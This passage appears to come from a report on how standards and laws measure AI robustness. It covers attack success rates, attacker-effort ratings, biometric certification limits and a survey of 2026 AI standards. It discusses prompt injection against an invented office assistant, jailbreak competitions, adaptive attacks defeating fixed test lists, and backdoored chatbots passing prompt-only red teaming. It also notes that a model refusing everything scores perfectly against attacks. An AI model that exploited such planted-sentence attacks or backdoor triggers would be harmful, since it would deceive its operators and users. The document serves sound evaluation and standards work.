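A judge's false alarms distort a low rate in the same way as wrong labels do. Suppose attacks on a model really succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers (invented figures). It will report about 5.9%. A limit of 2% would then fail a model that meets it comfortably. If people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the tester can correct for this by calculating

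α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

When the success rate is low, a small error in the estimated false positive rate badly distorts the result, so it is safer to have people check every reported success.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success, goals and conditions before the test, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. Many of the studies they reviewed gave no clear method for calculating the attack success rate. Testers often can't repair a comparison afterwards without very detailed logs, so a standard should require them to keep the result of every attempt. Anyone could then recalculate the rate for one try, ten tries or a hundred. These conditions don't apply to a team that only wants to find weaknesses, which can do useful work without counting anything.

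### Measuring the attacker's effort

Even a well-defined success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. Most people would rather own a safe that one method always opens after a month's work than a safe that one in a hundred passers-by can open. Evaluators of conventional security products have therefore long rated attacks by effort.

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards and operating systems. The scheme's evaluation method, *CEM:2022* (2022), uses five factors to rate the "attack potential" needed to develop and carry out an attack. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented attack in which a planted sentence makes the office assistant from earlier sections send out a confidential file.

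| Factor | How evaluators grade it | Attack on the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | In steps from less than a day to more than six months | Nine days to find a sentence that works |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, or several kinds of expert | One expert in prompt injection |
| Knowledge of the product | By what the attacker has to know about its design and operation | The public documentation |
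| Window of opportunity | By the access the attacker needs | A shared folder, for an hour |
| Equipment | By the hardware and software the attacker needs | A laptop and a paid account |

Versions for particular products adapt the list of factors. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and access to the product.

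Evaluators give points for each factor, and the total places the attack on a scale of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high. A developer seeking a certificate for resistance to moderate attackers has to show that nobody with moderate attack potential can exploit the product. Evaluators record weaknesses that take more than that to exploit as residual vulnerabilities, so a product can pass even when there are known ways to break it. This makes the approach attractive for AI models, because expert attackers have so far broken every model they seriously tried to break.

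The factors can partly replace one another. An expert needs less time than a beginner, and better equipment can make up for missing skill. If an attack can work in several ways, the evaluators rate the combination of factors that demands the least from the attacker overall.

The points are less precise than they look. According to the Common Criteria, the values in the tables are "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may have to adjust them to the technology. Evaluators often estimate what exploiting a weakness would take instead of exploiting it. They also can't tell from the points how likely an attack is, because that depends on how much somebody wants what the product protects. Like robust accuracy measured with attacks, a rating is only an upper limit on the system's resistance, since another team may find an easier attack.

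For language models, a bigger difficulty is that an attack can be much harder to find than to repeat. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) has evaluators rate identification and exploitation separately and add the points, because a complete attack needs both. That makes sense for hardware, where an attacker may have to open up every device. But if an expert takes three weeks to find a sentence that hijacks the office assistant and then posts it online, everybody else can repeat the attack in about a minute, and the sum badly overstates their effort.

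A standard for language models should therefore require testers to report the two kinds of effort separately and to check whether an attack also works in other scenarios and on other models. In the competition with 13 models, CAISI and its partners found families of attacks that worked across many scenarios and models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. After months of work on the strongest model, an attacker can therefore need little extra work to attack a weaker one.

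### Expert hours to a first success

When testing an AI model's safeguards, evaluators can reduce the five factors to a single number by fixing all but time. They choose experts of a stated kind, give them the same access and tools, set one goal, and record how many hours each expert works before the first success.

In an invented example, five experts independently attack the office assistant for up to 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two fail. Nobody can calculate the average time to succeed without knowing how long the other two would have needed, but the median is 31 hours regardless. The fastest expert took 6 hours, and among 100 experts somebody would probably be faster. A bank with many enemies should care about the fastest attacker, so a standard has to specify whether its limit applies to the median or the minimum.

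If all the experts fail, the strength of that evidence depends on how many hours they spent trying. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three implies that 200 expert hours without a success rule out only rates above about one success in 67 hours, with 95% confidence. That assumption is doubtful, since people learn as they go and may succeed just after the test ends.

The competition's 250,000 attempts average about 19,000 per model, but this count doesn't measure effort, because an attempt could be a sentence typed in ten seconds or the result of a week's thought.

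### Ratings that expire

Critics of effort-based ratings object that attacks take less effort as tools improve. An attack that takes an expert three weeks this year may take an AI agent one afternoon next year, but the certificate will still list three weeks. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure devices, already lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. Agents could also affect ratings of expertise, since a beginner with a capable agent may no longer count as a beginner.

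The objection is sound, but a rating can carry an expiry date. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard requires resistance for at least 20 working days, a product withstands attack for 40, and the time needed to break it halves every year. The certificate should then last one year, after which the developer has to have the product retested with the attack tools then available. The pass mark stays at 20 days, so the product has to improve to keep its certificate.

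The time needed for an attack can drop to almost nothing overnight if somebody publishes a working method. The certificate's expiry date can therefore only set the longest permitted interval between tests, and the certificate has to end early if such a method is published. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can respond by changing the model or restricting access. If people have already downloaded the model, withdrawing the certificate only warns new users.

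Success rates go out of date for the same reason, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed. But with effort-based ratings, evaluators must state the time, skills and equipment they assumed, so later readers can see which assumptions no longer hold.

### A precedent in fingerprints and faces

Biometric devices, such as a phone's fingerprint reader or face recognition, already have numerical limits for both ordinary error and attack. The ISO/IEC 19795 standards cover errors that occur when nobody is trying to deceive the device. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which somebody holds, for example, a gelatine finger to the sensor or a mask to the camera.

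The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes logging in without passwords, builds on both standards in its certification programme. Version 4.1 of FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) uses three metrics:

- The false accept rate is the share of cases in which the device accepts another person who makes no effort to pass for the owner.
- The false reject rate is the share of cases in which the device turns its owner away.
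- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed, which laboratories calculate separately for each type of attack.

Biometric components for login devices can qualify at four levels.

| Limit | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False rejects | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Successful attacks, for each type | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
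| People in the test for false accepts and rejects | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |

At the two levels with only 25 people, the manufacturer also has to document its own evidence that false accepts stay at or below 0.01%.

At the strictest level, the share of attacks a device is allowed to accept is 700 times the share of innocent strangers it is allowed to accept. The FIDO Alliance notes that the false accept rate provides no information about a dedicated attack. The Alliance doesn't justify the gap, but an attacker needs a copy of the owner's fingerprint or face, and usually the owner's phone as well, so few people will ever face such an attack.

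For the attack test, a laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses 14 types of attack, six from an easier level and eight from a harder one. Modelling clay, gelatine made to a particular recipe and a certain brand of wood glue would count as three types. The laboratory makes one fake per person and type, 210 in all, and presents each fake ten times. The device may accept at most 10 of the 150 presentations of each type under the 7% limit, and at most 22 under the 15% limit.

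Several details of this procedure would be worth copying. The manufacturer has to fix the device's sensitivity for the whole test, so it can't use a strict setting against attacks and a lenient one for owners. False rejects are limited for the same reason as blanks from the road-sign recogniser, since a device that rejected everybody would be perfectly safe from attack. A language model that refuses every request would likewise have an attack success rate of 0%, so a standard that limits successful attacks also needs to limit refusals of harmless requests.

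The laboratory must also check that each fake is good enough to test with, for example by showing that it fools a similar reader without attack detection. Faulty attacks have made many defences of image classifiers look strong, and this check guards against the same problem. Four of the eight harder types of fake must be tailored to the device's technology, so a device can't pass just by recognising a standard set of materials.

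Setting a limit for each type prevents a device from offsetting poor results against gelatine with excellent results against masks. For programs that compare a person's face with an identity document online, FIDO adds a second limit of 84 successes among the 2,100 presentations of all types. A program that accepted ten presentations of each type would meet the limit for each type but exceed this one, with 140 successes.

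### What the biometric limits leave out

Even for fingerprints, the FIDO test doesn't account for sampling error in the attack results. FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to stay below the limit for false accepts and false rejects, but for attacks it compares only the observed rate with the limit. If a device accepts a fake in 10 of 150 presentations (6.7%), the same 80% calculation would give an upper end of about 9%. That calculation treats the presentations as independent, although they come from only 15 fakes.

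The problem with the two language models also applies to this count. The ten successes could all come from one person's fake that works every time, or from ten people's fakes that each work once in ten presentations. Phones commonly ask for a PIN after several failures. A thief who gets five tries could unlock about 7% of owners' phones in the first case and 27% in the second. The device passes in both cases, but laboratories could easily show the difference by reporting how many of the 15 people had a fake that worked at least once.

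A certificate is weak evidence of resistance to attacks outside the chosen types. The programme concentrates on attacks that need minimal expertise, and manufacturers learn the recipes for them well before the test. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a manipulated video directly into the system. For such injection attacks on face verification, FIDO requires only that the manufacturer document its protections and that the laboratory check the documents. The programme does add attack types as techniques spread, including deepfake videos in 2023.

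The limits are conventions. A draft from January 2018 required success rates below 20% for most attack types and below 50% for all of them. FIDO tightened the limit to 7% in 2020 and reintroduced a laxer level, at 15%, a year later. Other programmes set different limits. iBeta's *Biometrics ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), a summary from a testing laboratory, describes a test with attacks such as silicone, latex and resin masks, in which no more than 1% may succeed and the material for each type may cost up to $300. This combines a success rate with a simple measure of effort. The 1% and 7% limits are not directly comparable, because the attacks differ.

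### What general-purpose models lack

FIDO can set such limits because a biometric device has a narrow task. It decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and nobody has to interpret the result because the phone either unlocks or doesn't. A general-purpose language model writes letters, programs and medical explanations, and the same answer about a poison may be harmful to one user and useful to another. The people writing a standard for such models would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the ten political requests show how easy it is to get that definition wrong.

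People can also list the types of presentation attack. Each attack must pass through a sensor, so the list consists mainly of materials and ways of making fakes. Language models face what CAISI calls an "enormous space of possible natural language attacks". A committee could list known families, such as role play or instructions hidden in documents, and set a limit for each, but the best attack on a particular model may belong to a family that nobody has named.

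Accredited laboratories are easier to provide. FIDO accredits laboratories, approves the attacks they choose and checks that different laboratories use equivalent ones. Language models could be tested under a similar arrangement, but laboratories would have to keep their staff trained in new attacks and show that their teams can find planted weaknesses.

Biometric attacks are also slow and hard to reuse. A thief needs a separate fake for each victim, and a phone can stop accepting fingerprints after a few failures. Someone attacking a language model can send thousands of requests, open a new account after each suspension and share a successful prompt with anyone. An attack success rate of 7% that is tolerable for a phone with five tries could therefore be too high for a chatbot with no limit on tries.

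A product built on a general-purpose model can regain some of these advantages. For the office assistant, a standard could list a dozen harmful results that a machine can verify, such as a confidential file arriving at an outside address. An accredited team of five would have two weeks and 100,000 queries to develop attacks, then try the best ones 25 times each on new documents. The assistant would pass if each serious result occurred in at most 1% of the scenarios within 25 tries and if it still completed 95% of ordinary tasks. The certificate would last a year, or until somebody published a relevant attack. These numbers are invented, and a committee would have to argue about each one, as FIDO's members evidently did. The developer of the underlying model can't use the same list, because other customers will connect the model to bank accounts, laboratories or power stations, where the serious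 results are different.

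## What published standards and laws require in 2026

Standards and laws for AI systems in general almost never set numerical limits like those in the FIDO Alliance's biometric programme. They differ in whether they distinguish attacks from distribution shift and ordinary error, whether they prescribe a test method, whether they set a numerical limit, and who decides that a system has passed. Most describe how an organisation should choose its tests, but leave the organisation to choose the method, set any limits and decide whether the system has passed.

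### Choosing tests by risk

The broadest international document is TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing that ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing. It applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Anyone who claims to follow it must use the 29119 test process and documentation format, and decide how to treat each risk that testing can address.

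Suppose a hospital follows the specification for the X-ray program. Staff list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each event is, rank the risks and choose a test for each. One risk might be the older scanner at a partner clinic. The hospital could check whether the training data include images from such scanners, or run the finished program on the clinic's images. It could also decide against testing, because the specification allows an organisation to accept a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan where that works better. A hospital can therefore follow the specification without finding out how well the program works on images from the older scanner.

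The specification adds two stages to the usual sequence of software tests. Data quality testing examines the data behind a model, and model testing checks that the model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use". The clauses on risks and test stages give no figure for acceptable performance.

They also sort risks by the part of the system concerned, such as the data, the model or the inputs, rather than by cause. A tampered X-ray and a blurry one from an old scanner both belong under inputs. The definitions include shift only as "concept drift", where input data change over time and performance drops. The partner clinic's scanner was old from the start, so this definition doesn't cover it.

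Three other parts of the series are unfinished. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs) by means other than testing, such as mathematical proof and simulation. ISO/IEC (2025) put a first draft to a vote that ended in September 2025, then referred it back to the committee in October. A second draft from ISO/IEC (2026) followed. The first draft explicitly doesn't specify a single approach for all AI systems. Its overview mentions adversarial examples as a case of instability under slight changes to the input, but doesn't distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones.

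Part 7, the planned document on red teaming, will cover attack vectors, planning, execution and reporting for all types of AI system, according to ISO/IEC. The project dates from April 2025. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage, in its project entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The scope describes the document as guidance and doesn't mention a pass mark.

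Part 8 would cover systems that answer text with text, such as chatbots. ISO/IEC proposes the standard partly to make results comparable, but plans to leave out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. These aims are hard to reconcile because an attack success rate depends heavily on how often a laboratory sends each request. Part 8 could keep results comparable without prescribing a number of prompts by requiring laboratories to report how many they sent and how they counted successes.

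The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes data poisoning and model inversion. That keeps the work manageable, but it means a chatbot with a backdoor could do well in a part 8 assessment if no tester happened to type the trigger.

### Robustness and security as separate subjects

NIST's 2019 review found only one robustness project, which grew into a series of three documents on neural networks. The first, TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys existing methods. Tamponi and colleagues criticised its definition of robustness, which covers any circumstances at all. The second, 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods of proof. The third covers statistical methods. Its draft is dated December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the British standards body released it for comment in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence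 (AI)* (BSI, 2026).

The series sensibly divides the subject by kind of evidence rather than by cause. A proof that a network reads a digit correctly at every slant up to ten degrees holds whether an attacker or a careless writer slanted it. A statistical estimate from randomly slanted digits applies only to the careless writer. The choice between parts 2 and 3 therefore also determines which causes the result can cover, although someone must still set the limit on slant.

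ISO/IEC (2026) published a separate security standard, ISO/IEC 27090, in October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI systems. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's commentary, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, but largely disregards accidental causes such as design flaws and bugs.

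27090 separates attacks from other causes of failure by leaving the other causes out. It provides information on threats and countermeasures, not a test. A company could follow its advice on prompt injection and still not know whether a planted sentence gets through once in ten tries or once in ten thousand. The standard is also written from the owner's point of view. The consultancy notes that it doesn't deal with people who misuse an AI system to harm others, so it doesn't cover the fraudster with the translation program.

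### The American drafts

Horvitz and colleagues asked in 2021 for guidance on testing both kinds of failure "in the near term". NIST has since released an outline for a general testing standard. Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 29 July 2025 as the release date. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still listed only the outline for testing, while NIST had published the first full public version of a companion draft on documentation.

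NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes how it could become an international standard. NIST will first turn it into a "zero draft" and submit that to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC group responsible for AI. If the group accepts the project, its members will write the standard by consensus, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor.

The outline partly separates the causes. It lists security, functional safety and deliberate misuse as separate concerns that an organisation should address, but mentions shift elsewhere, as a reason why results expire. It also warns that if an organisation reduces "security" to the security of the model, its findings will miss the infrastructure around the model and won't describe the system's security at all.

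NIST defines testing more narrowly than most people would, as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining measurable characteristics. Evaluation is the broader term. By this definition, an expert team that improvises attacks is doing an evaluation, because nobody could repeat its work step by step. A standard that required only "testing" in this sense could be met by running a fixed attack program, without involving an expert.

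The outline prescribes no methods because, according to NIST, the field is changing too fast, formal verification of large models is generally out of reach, and many findings will be probabilities instead of certainties. NIST discusses individual methods only in an appendix, which it calls "necessarily incomplete". However, the appendix describes supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature, with well-established methods. The X-ray program and the road-sign recogniser both use supervised learning, so the argument about rapid change applies less to them than to chatbots.

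NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a second, more practical document on 7 August, the draft AI 200-2, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's objectives and ends with a custom assessment. In the assessment, an AI system goes through "events". These events and "tools" together produce data on "blocks", each related to something the organisation wants to measure.

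In a hypothetical evaluation of the office assistant, a company might make accidental leaks one block and resistance to planted sentences another. It could then hold one event with ordinary documents and another with hired attackers. The framework allows a company to separate the causes properly in this way, but it also allows a company to leave out the attackers. Its purpose is to let organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards.

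### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, unlike the voluntary drafts in the United States. It places its main testing duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or rate people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life.

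The article treats unintentional and intentional failures in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. The paragraph also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

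Together with the general accuracy requirement, this roughly matches the division into ordinary error, shift and attack. The Act doesn't use the term "distributional shift", but a new scanner or a changed refund rule fits reasonably well under inconsistencies in the environment.

Intent and authorisation together determine which paragraph applies. The innocent sentence in the staff handbook falls under paragraph 4, but it would fall under paragraph 5 if an outsider had planted it. A loan applicant who words an application to mislead a credit model is harder to classify, because the bank invited him to submit it. One could argue that he isn't an unauthorised third party, or that the bank authorised him to apply but not to manipulate the result. A provider that tests for both kinds of failure doesn't need to settle the question.

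Article 15 specifies no failure rate, attack success rate or minimum effort for an attacker, and it does not quantify "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible". Paragraph 2 only tasks the European Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. The wording on attack is especially hard to apply literally because skilled attackers have broken every model in the large competitions. Either no such system is resilient, or resilience is a matter of degree and the Act does not specify the degree required.

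Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose, which are in effect acceptance criteria. Article 13 requires them to state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. Providers must therefore set a limit and disclose it, but the limit can be lenient as long as it counts as appropriate.

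For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also judges the result in an internal assessment. An outside body examines some biometric systems and many products that need such an examination under other EU safety laws. Public authorities can investigate once a system is on the market, but they would then have to argue about the meaning of "appropriate" with a provider that has many test results on file.

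Article 15 doesn't require providers to attack their own systems, although it is hard to see how else they could show resilience. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. It refers to standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't specify them.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that already need outside approval. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

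### The European standards that should fill the gap

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them and, if it is satisfied with the results, publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A number in a harmonised standard would therefore have considerable force, even though the standard is voluntary.

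CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing standards to support the EU AI Act, have finished the parts about organisations first. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published standards from their joint AI committee and 35 in development. The published standards include EN 18286, on quality management for the purposes of the Act, while those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are still in development.

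A single draft, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), describes high-level requirements for AI in general and a method for adapting them to particular applications. Comments closed in January 2026.

The committee seems to have rearranged the series since then, and the official listings contradict one another. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still titles part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but gives its subject as transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists part 2 as transparency. CEN-CENELEC now has a separate part 4 for accuracy, a project that DIN dates to 4 August 2026. None of these entries shows which part will contain the robustness requirements. Starting in August 2026 leaves less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply, and providers need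 time to carry out whatever tests the standard requires.

The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is further along. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to public enquiry in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. It covers the kinds of attack that Article 15 lists. According to its abstract, it will also provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given security goal. Such a criterion could be a number or a yes-or-no check, such as whether the assistant is prevented from sending files while it reads outside documents.

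ETSI, a third European standards body, has already published an AI security standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to the end of its life. Developers have to include security testing before they release a system, and they should use independent testers with relevant skills. The standard covers the choice of testers better than most of the other documents do, but it doesn't set an acceptable success rate for attacks. The Commission addressed its request for the AI Act's standards to CEN and CENELEC, so following ETSI's standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

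### Cars, where the standards already split by cause

The car industry has separate standards for different causes of failure, and all of them could apply to the road-sign recogniser. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, such as when fog keeps the recogniser from reading a sign. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity threats, such as an intruder replacing the recogniser's software through the car's internet connection.

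For the strictest of its four safety levels, ISO 26262 offers a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. A numerical target is possible because engineers can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the components, without testing a car for the 300 million failure-free hours needed to confirm it by the rule of three. Software doesn't wear out, and there are no comparable data for it, so the standard instead prescribes software development and testing methods that become stricter with the safety level.

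Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion and uses it to determine how much testing is enough. The standard suggests principles for setting the criterion, such as being at least as safe as an existing system or reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Engineers work to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. Most of the argument about testing learned systems concerns the unknown ones, since nobody can list them.

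ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to rate how feasible each attack is. One of its rating methods adapts the concept of attack potential from the Common Criteria. The feasibility and the possible damage together determine the level of risk, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain that risk.

A sticker on a road sign could fall under either standard. ISO/SAE 21434 seems to apply because somebody put the sticker there to deceive cars, although he never touched the car's electronics. But one could equally treat the altered sign as part of the surroundings, like a faded sign, and test it under ISO 21448. If the two teams don't talk to each other, each may assume the other has tested the stickers. Separate standards therefore need a rule for such cases. The simplest would be for both teams to test them, one by sampling damaged signs from real roads and the other by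 searching for the sticker that misleads the car most.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It covers development errors, random hardware errors, and outputs that aren't good enough. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the model and its data from the safety needs of the whole car, then argue from evidence that they have met those requirements. The document sets no general limit on errors such as missed speed-limit signs. Starting with the whole car is the right approach, because a missed sign matters much more in a car that brakes by itself than in one that only displays the limit.

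Manufacturers don't always decide for themselves whether their products comply. Under UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new cars, an approval authority checks how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity and has a vehicle of each type tested to see whether the documented protections are there. Cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. Later rules are to add the Act's requirements to those laws.

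### Process or number?

Supporters of process standards argue that no single failure rate suits AI systems as different as a spam filter and a program that looks for pneumonia, and that a limit written for all systems would be either useless or impossible to meet. In its comments on the NIST outline, TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised the agency for choosing an overarching framework over mandatory methods. TechNet's support is unsurprising, since its members would have to carry out any mandatory tests, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

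Their other main argument is that test methods go out of date faster than committees can write standards. The ISO/IEC group behind 27090 began work in 2022 and published the standard in October 2026. The consultancy's commentary notes that chatbots spread to the general public in between. If the group had fixed a set of attacks and a permitted success rate at the start, it would probably have concentrated on image classifiers and been little help to a company worried about prompt injection. A process that requires the company to identify current threats for itself avoids this problem.

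A provider can comply by choosing an easy test. Suppose the maker of the road-sign recogniser identifies fog as a risk, sets a 10% limit on missed signs in advance, and tests on 20 signs, allowing two misses. A recogniser that misses 15% of signs in fog has about a 40% chance of passing. If the maker can retest on another 20 signs after each failure, the chance of passing within three rounds is about 79%. The records would contain a risk assessment, a criterion fixed beforehand and a successful test.

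The maker has even more freedom when testing against attacks. The retests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a maker using a fixed list of known attacks can truthfully report a success rate near 1% for a defence that adaptive attacks nearly always break. A process standard can even penalise thorough testing. Suppose two makers have equally good sign recognisers. One searches for stickers for 20 days and reports that the best design fools its recogniser on 12% of signs, while the other stops after a day and reports 2%. A buyer who compares the figures will choose the second recogniser.

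Documentation can expose such choices to experts. NIST wants reports to explain what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are and why they chose their methods. An expert who reads that the maker tested only 20 signs, or searched for only one day, will see that the testing was weak. This helps a buyer such as an aircraft company with its own engineers. But a job applicant screened by an AI program will never see the report, and under the AI Act an authority may read it only after something has gone wrong.

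Neither argument for process standards rules out numerical requirements. The variety of systems is a reason to set limits in standards for particular uses, as the biometrics industry has done. Methods go out of date, so a standard shouldn't fix a list of attacks, but the arithmetic of sampling doesn't change. A general standard could require a 95% confidence bound with any claimed failure rate, and forbid repeating a failed test without changing the system. The maker that tested on 20 signs would then have to report that two misses are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28%.

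For attacks, a general standard could set a minimum number of hours of adaptive testing by people independent of the developer, instead of a success rate, and require more hours where a failure could cause more harm. It would also have to require a check of the testers' skill. These rules would not set a permitted failure rate where nobody can justify one, but they would remove the easiest ways to pass.

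Developers work towards whatever a standard measures, so numerical limits can lead them to neglect other failures. A car maker that has to meet a limit on errors in fog, for example, may neglect snow. If a limit is too lenient, the maker of a poor product can also defend it by saying that it met the standard. Limits are still worth setting for ordinary errors in well-defined tasks, where people trust the metrics. For attacks on general-purpose models, a limit would be almost meaningless unless it specified the attacker's effort, so committees are right to be reluctant to set one.

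### The documents side by side

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Separates attack from shift and error? | Prescribes a test method? | Sets a number? | Who decides the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, AI testing | Published November 2025 | No, sorts risks by part of the system | A process for choosing tests | Not for acceptable performance | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Second draft | Not in its overview | Several approaches, none for all systems | No general limit | The organisation |
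| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | Early project | Covers red teaming only | Guidance on planning and reporting | None in its scope | Still open |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, text systems | Proposed; in development | Partly, through red teaming with prompts | Qualitative specification | No, by design | Still open |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness | Parts 1 and 2 published, part 3 in draft | No, divides by kind of evidence | Guidance on proofs and statistics | No general limit | The organisation |
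| ISO/IEC 27090, security | Published October 2026 | Covers attack only | No, advice on threats | No | The organisation |
| NIST outline on testing | Outline | Partly, as separate concerns | No | No | The organisation |
| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft | If the organisation chooses to | A method for building assessments | No general limit | The organisation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, in paragraphs 4 and 5 | No | No | Usually the provider, then the authorities |
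| prEN 18229, accuracy and robustness | Drafts under rearrangement | Attack has its own draft | Still open | Still open | As under the AI Act |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Public enquiry | Covers attack only | Still open | "Objective criteria" planned | As under the AI Act |
| ETSI EN 304 223, security | Published | Covers security only | Requires testing, not a particular test | No | Developer and operator |
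| ISO 26262, malfunctions | Published | Covers faults only | Yes, by safety level | Yes, for random hardware failures | Manufacturer and assessors |
| ISO 21448, insufficient performance | Published | Covers error and shift | A process with a choice of methods | The manufacturer sets it | Manufacturer |
| ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle security | Published | Covers attack only | A process with a choice of methods | No general limit | Manufacturer; an authority under UN rules |
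| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in vehicles | Published December 2024 | Covers faults and insufficient outputs | A process for building a safety argument | No general limit | Manufacturer |

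## Whether passing one kind of test is evidence for the other

Testing a system separately for ordinary error, distributional shift and attack is expensive, so it would help if a pass in one test counted towards another. The argument for a single standard covering accidents and attacks has three steps:

1. A failure does the same harm whatever caused it.
2. Both kinds of failure come from the same weakness in the model.
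3. One body of evidence can therefore serve for both.

### Equal harm, up to a point

If the X-ray program misses a patient's pneumonia, it makes no difference to the patient whether an old scanner or an attacker caused the error. Owotogbe and colleagues see both kinds of robustness as a matter of whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance when the inputs change. This is a good reason to define failure the same way for both tests.

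A system that fails equally often in both kinds of test may still cause more harm under attack. If a road-sign recogniser misreads 1% of signs by accident, the errors are spread across motorways and empty village lanes. An attacker can choose the sign outside a school and add stickers that make the recogniser read 30 as 80. Tests for intentional and unintentional failures may therefore need different maximum failure rates.

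### The geometric case for a common weakness

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treat every possible picture as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. The points a classifier gets wrong form its error set. Random noise moves a picture to a random point nearby, while an attacker looks for the nearest point in the error set.

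The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose error set has a flat boundary. If noise of strength σ in each colour value causes an error rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

*d* = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

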